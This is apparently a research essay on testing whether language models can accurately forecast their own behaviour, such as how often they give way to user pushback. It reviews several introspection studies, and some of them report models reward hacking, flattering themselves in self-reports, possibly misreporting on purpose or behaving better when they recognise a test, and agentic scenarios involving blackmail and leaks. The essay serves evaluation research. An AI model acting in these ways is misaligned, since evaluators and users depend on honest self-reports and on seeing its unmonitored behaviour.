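A model's forecast of how often it will keep its answer after an objection is testable if it includes the sampling settings, as in "With one response to each objection, at a temperature of 1 and without top-p or top-k limits, I will keep my answer 95% of the time." If the model reasons before it replies, the forecast should also give the effort setting. If the service takes a majority vote over several responses, the forecast should give the number of votes and specify whether the 95% refers to a single response or to the result of the vote. If users can't change the settings, the forecast can only refer to the service's defaults. It then needs the model's version and a date, because the company may change those defaults.

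The model can't observe most of these settings, so the evaluator should include them in the question. The evaluator can easily check whether the model uses them by asking for one forecast at a temperature of 0.5 and another at 2, then running the model at both. If both forecasts are 95% but the keep rates are 99% and 77%, the model isn't taking temperature into account, and its forecast can't be accurate at both settings.

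When a user has only the figure "95%", the fairest test uses the settings of the service that gave it, because the same settings will apply the next time the user pushes back.

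## Whether a self-prediction is about the particular model

A model's prediction of its own behavior can be accurate without reflecting anything specific to that model. Suppose a model predicts that it will keep its answer in 95% of exchanges where a user pushes back, and the measured rate is close to that once an evaluator has settled which runs to count and which settings to use. If most chatbots keep their answers in about 92% of such exchanges, any of them could do as well by predicting 95%. The model may have learned from its training text how AI assistants usually behave and restated that description in the first person.

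The source of a forecast matters to a user only if the model is unusual, and unusual models are the ones an evaluator most needs to find. If a mistake in training caused one model to give way in half of its conversations, a forecast based on AI assistants in general would still give it about a 95% chance of not giving way.

### What to compare a self-prediction with

The simplest baseline uses only the overall rate. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) describe a model whose answer changes on 5% of questions after a prompt edit. The model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". They therefore measure how much a model improves on a dummy predictor, which always gives the most common outcome or, for questions about rates, the average rate.

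Beating the dummy predictor shows that a model can tell one question from another, but it could do that with general knowledge. A model might correctly forecast that it gives way more often in long chats because it has learned that chatbots do. To find out whether a forecast is about the particular model, an evaluator can compare it with forecasts from other sources:

- The same model's answer to the same question about AI assistants in general, known as a generic-agent control.
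- Other models' answers about themselves.
- Other models' measured behavior, with no questions asked of any model.

Models' measured behavior is a demanding baseline because it reflects what they do rather than what they expect to do. A self-prediction can be less accurate than this baseline and still reflect some self-knowledge. There is stronger evidence against self-knowledge if the model predicts its own behavior no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI assistants in general.

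### Nine evaluations with a generic control

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar made all of these comparisons with nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-size models, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low. Five evaluations cover demographic bias, knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (here, choosing an answer because it earns more points, even though the model believes it is wrong). In the other four, the model acts as an agent, for instance as an airline assistant whose customers demand things the airline's policy forbids.

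Each evaluation measures a rate for each of several conditions. The sycophancy evaluation is the closest to the invented example, and its conditions are academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on each subject, and the user insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then abandons.

The model also predicts its rate for each subject. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so it depends on whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives way more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as the invented model would by predicting 95% for everything. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject.

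Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions using some of the conditions. They then wrote down their claims and what would count as a failure, and scored the remaining conditions once. This frozen test split kept them from picking whichever wording happened to suit the test.

### The noise ceiling

Even someone who knew every true rate wouldn't get a correlation of +1, because chance affects the measured rates. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect. If the true rates have a standard deviation of σ, and sampling adds an average variance of e² to each measured rate, the ceiling is

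√(σ² / (σ² + e²))

In the earlier example of 20 rewordings, the true keep rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, so σ² is 0.0144. With 50 samples per rewording, e² is 0.0024 and the ceiling is 0.93. With only five samples, e² is 0.024 and the ceiling falls to 0.61, so a correlation of +0.5 would be very good.

The ratio inside the square root is the reliability of the measurement. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating pairs of repeat measurements. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation where it was below 0.5 or where the model's behavior never varied, which removed 15 of the 108 combinations. In nine of the 15, the model never misbehaved in any test condition, and seven of those nine involved Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. The study therefore provides less evidence about the models that behave best.

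### Asking about itself and asking about AI in general

The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behavior, for all nine evaluations and for sycophancy alone.

| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.37 |
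| The model about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact test items | +0.35 | +0.43 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 | +0.67 |

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. (Kocielnik and colleagues likewise found no relationship between statements and behavior for sycophancy across separate sessions.) Seeing the exact items helped, but the models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" then predicted their own behavior about as well as their answers about themselves did. The paired difference was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking a model about itself is probably small.

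The figure of +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so it doesn't follow that any one of them predicts Llama's behavior better than Llama does. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behavior. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behavior and at +0.25 with that of other models.

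Giving a model a record of its own behavior in other conditions raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models tested, reached +0.28 with the same records. The information in the records helped, but the models that had produced them were no better at using it than Claude Sonnet 4 was.

The description of the situation addressed the model as "you", which could have led it to base its answer on itself even when the question was about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tried both questions again on the development conditions. With the exact items, the correlation was +0.37 when the final question was about the model and +0.38 when it was about a typical AI assistant.

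### How much there was to know

If all models behave alike, a model's self-knowledge can't show up as an advantage over general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation belongs to one model as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between its behavior and the average behavior of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for the airline policy.

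Failing to find self-knowledge on the knowledge questions is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In the airline evaluation, the model had far more to know about itself, but it saw only the opening of a long exchange, and the test had just seven conditions. The sycophancy test is fairer than either because it falls between them in how much there was to know, and the model saw everything that defined each condition.

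Predictions from the exact items also give the best evidence of something beyond shared knowledge. After allowing for what other models' behavior predicts, these predictions still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with the models' own behavior across all evaluations (interval +0.05 to +0.20). For sycophancy it was +0.21, though the claims written down in advance did not include that breakdown. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat this as proof of self-knowledge. A model's predictions may reflect something in a question that the average of the other models misses, and they would reflect the same thing if it were predicting another model.

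A model might also know more about itself than it reports. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey method for sensitive topics, in which respondents reveal only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives its rate without anyone having to admit to it. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, the average correlation was 0.00. An informal wording with a reassurance that "models do this all the time" worked for Llama 4 Maverick on one evaluation, with a correlation of +0.47, but not for other models. Blandfort and Pawar concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and they couldn't tell whether models had recognized some of the tests and behaved better because of it.

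### The flattering shift

The word "you" did consistently shift predictions in the model's favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On knowledge, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted higher accuracy for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests, but the interval for the 15-point figure is fairly narrow, at 11 to 19 points.

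For sycophancy, the models' predictions about themselves averaged 8 points below the measured rates, and their predictions about AI agents in general averaged 5 points above. Over all evaluations, asking about AI agents in general made the predictions less biased in the models' favor, but individually no more accurate. The average understatement fell from 19 points to 7, while the typical error was 27 points, compared with 25 when the models predicted their own behavior.

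An evaluator also should not correct a forecast by adding 15 points. The invented model forecasts that it will give way 5% of the time, and its measured rate is 8%. Adding 15 points would increase the error from 3 percentage points to 12.

In the wording tests with only a description, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI assistants. This suggests that the shift occurs because a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what it would do, but estimates a frequency when asked about AI assistants. An evaluator who asks a model to predict its own behavior may therefore get an answer that is closer to a commitment than to a forecast.

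### Larger models and models trained on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable difference between frontier and smaller models in how well they predicted their own behavior. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was only 0.02 higher for frontier models. With the exact items, the correlations were +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. The interval for the difference in self-reports runs from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to meet the limit they had set in advance for claiming no advantage, so frontier models could still be moderately better.

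They also trained four models, each on records of its own behavior. The records came from yes-or-no questions about the model's traits and preferences, and each model was trained to predict how much its agreement depended on whether "yes" or "no" affirmed the behavior. All four became better at predicting this for new categories of question. The correlation between Llama's predictions and its behavior rose from +0.46 before training to +0.93 afterwards.

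But predictions and behavior come from the same network, so training one can change the other. Training moved Llama's behavior on the target by 0.27 on average, on a scale from −1 to +1, and Gemma's by 0.05. After training, Qwen's predictions had a correlation of +0.95 with the behavior in its training records but +0.85 with its new behavior, so an evaluator who scores such a model against the old records would overrate it. (The paper's text gives Llama as the example of predictions fitting the old behavior better, but its figures show Llama's predictions fitting the new behavior better.)

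Training can also make a model easier to predict from the outside. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. A gain in self-knowledge therefore accounts for at most the remaining 0.09.

### Studies of single responses

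Other researchers have looked for self-knowledge in a narrower form, where a model predicts something about one response or one sentence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For sentences S₁ and S₂, a model's internal preference is

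log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives the sentence. They then asked each model in words which sentence was better, and tested how well its answers predicted its own internal preferences and those of every other model.

A model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. Song and colleagues therefore included models trained in the same way from different random starting points, and controlled for the similarity of each pair. With that control, they found no extra advantage for a model predicting itself. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25, although both usually favored the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, used four sets of 1,000 items and led to the same conclusion.

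The study that found no self-advantage suggests that Binder and colleagues may have found one partly because they had not controlled for similarity between models. The null result is also limited, because it covers open models from 2024 and judgments about language. The probability a model gives a sentence is further from everyday behavior than whether the model gives in to a user.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models with no special training predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). They tested about ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, on a benchmark of 796 items in four tasks. In these tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its response, predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it will favor after reasoning step by step, picks out which of several similar prompts led to a response, and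 guesses a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

The evidence is weaker than that result suggests. The paper's text describes a comparison with the average of all the other models, but the chart's caption refers to the best-scoring ones. The results also include an unexplained entry called "Self Introspection", which scores above the average of the ten listed models on predicting words and dilemmas but below it on the other two tasks. Nearly every model guessed over 90% of the secret words, so that task doesn't distinguish the models well. Naphade and colleagues also didn't include a question about AI in general or control for similarity.

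Blandfort and Pawar found that a model can have an advantage in predicting itself without self-knowledge. They showed models the exact knowledge questions and asked how another, named model would do. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own results (+0.28) than with those of the model it was asked about (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start a model on its own answer, which then influences its prediction about any model. That answer is private information of a sort, but the model isn't using it as knowledge of itself. These results come from the development conditions, where models showed a self-advantage on knowledge questions that largely vanished in the final test.

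### One response and a rate across situations

Even if Naphade and colleagues are right, their result need not conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*, because predicting a property of one response is different from predicting a rate across many situations. To predict the third word of its reply, a model can use the same computation that would produce the reply. The rate at which it gives way to users depends on how it responds to many different texts, so no single reply contains that rate, and the model could have the habit without any record of it.

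Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model that gains one ability also gains the other. Following Binder and colleagues' approach, they trained four models on 30,000 example questions about a property of the model's next response, and measured both abilities before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before | Accuracy on single responses, after | Change in correlation for rates, from a description | Change in correlation for rates, with exact items |
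|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | +0.02 | −0.07 |

Accuracy on single responses rose in all four, but the ability to predict rates barely changed. Their explanation is that information about the next response is already present while the model processes a prompt, so training only has to teach the model to report it. For a rate, training has to add a fact the model can recall, which applies only to the kinds of situation in the training data. They offer this as a hypothesis and didn't look inside the models.

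The results in the last column are hard to reconcile with this explanation. When given the exact items, a model predicts its behavior on one item at a time, and the researchers average the predictions. A model that had learned to anticipate its responses should have improved there. Perhaps what it had learned didn't apply, since predicting a second word is not much like predicting whether it will give in to a user. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction in their own test of pushback.

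An experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests that models can report on some general tendencies too. Researchers trained two models to give chosen weights to the attributes of the options they were comparing, then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the models' choices. General knowledge of AI assistants would be little help in this task, because the weights came from the training. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains, and improved reports of weights that the researchers had never trained. Models may find it easier to report a handful of weights in one kind of decision than how often they give way across all sorts of conversations, but the result is evidence against any claim that they can describe only their next response.

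Work from the second half of 2026 shows that training improves self-prediction but leaves open whether the improvement reflects self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in responses to real prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. Training models to predict how such edits would change their own responses also improved their predictions on prompts from a different source. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that this involves introspection. Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three families of open models, but when they tested predictions across models, they found no consistent sign that the gains came from privileged access.

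*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also reports a finding by Song and others that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also calls the results mixed. The favorable evidence mostly concerns a model's predictions of what it will do with one exact message. The invented model's condition, "If a user pushes back", covers a whole class of conversations, for which the evidence of self-knowledge is much weaker.

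### Scoring with a generic baseline

An evaluator should report two scores for every self-prediction, one for the model's forecast about itself and one for its forecast about AI assistants in general. The two questions should have the same items, wording and settings, and the evaluator should ask them in separate conversations.

Suppose the invented model gives a separate forecast for each of the three situations in its original traffic, then answers the same questions about AI assistants in general. The average error in the table weights each situation by its share of the traffic, and a positive figure means the forecast was too high.

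| Forecast | Short chats | Long chats | Special system prompt | Average error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True keep rates | 95% | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.0853 |
| The overall rate every time | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0 | 0.1018 |
| The model about itself | 98% | 89% | 65% | +5.6 points | 0.0910 |
| The model about AI assistants in general | 91% | 77% | 45% | −3.3 points | 0.0867 |

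The model's forecasts about itself give no evidence of knowledge particular to that model, because its forecasts about AI assistants in general score better. An evaluator who compared the self-forecasts only with the overall rate might mistake their good score for self-knowledge.

The evaluator should also report bias separately from ranking, because one can be good while the other is bad. In the example, both sets of forecasts put the three situations in the right order, but the model's forecasts about itself are too favorable in every one. If b is the average error, the penalty for inaccurate forecasts is b² plus the variance of the errors around b. For the model's forecasts about itself, the penalty is 0.0058, including 0.0031 from b². Deciding where to add safeguards requires the ranking, while deciding whether the failure rate is acceptable requires the bias. Three situations are too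 few for a meaningful correlation, so a test of ranking needs many more.

Where the data exist, it is worth adding a comparison with other models' measured behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, predictions based on other models' behavior had a typical error of 18 points and almost no bias, while self-predictions from the exact items had a typical error of 23 points. If evaluators can't measure a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behavior of a similar model, or using the exact items to ask about AI agents in general. Testing the model on invented versions of the situation was less dependable, with an average correlation of only +0.14. However, the correlation reached +0.56 for scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, where this method predicted behavior better than any other.
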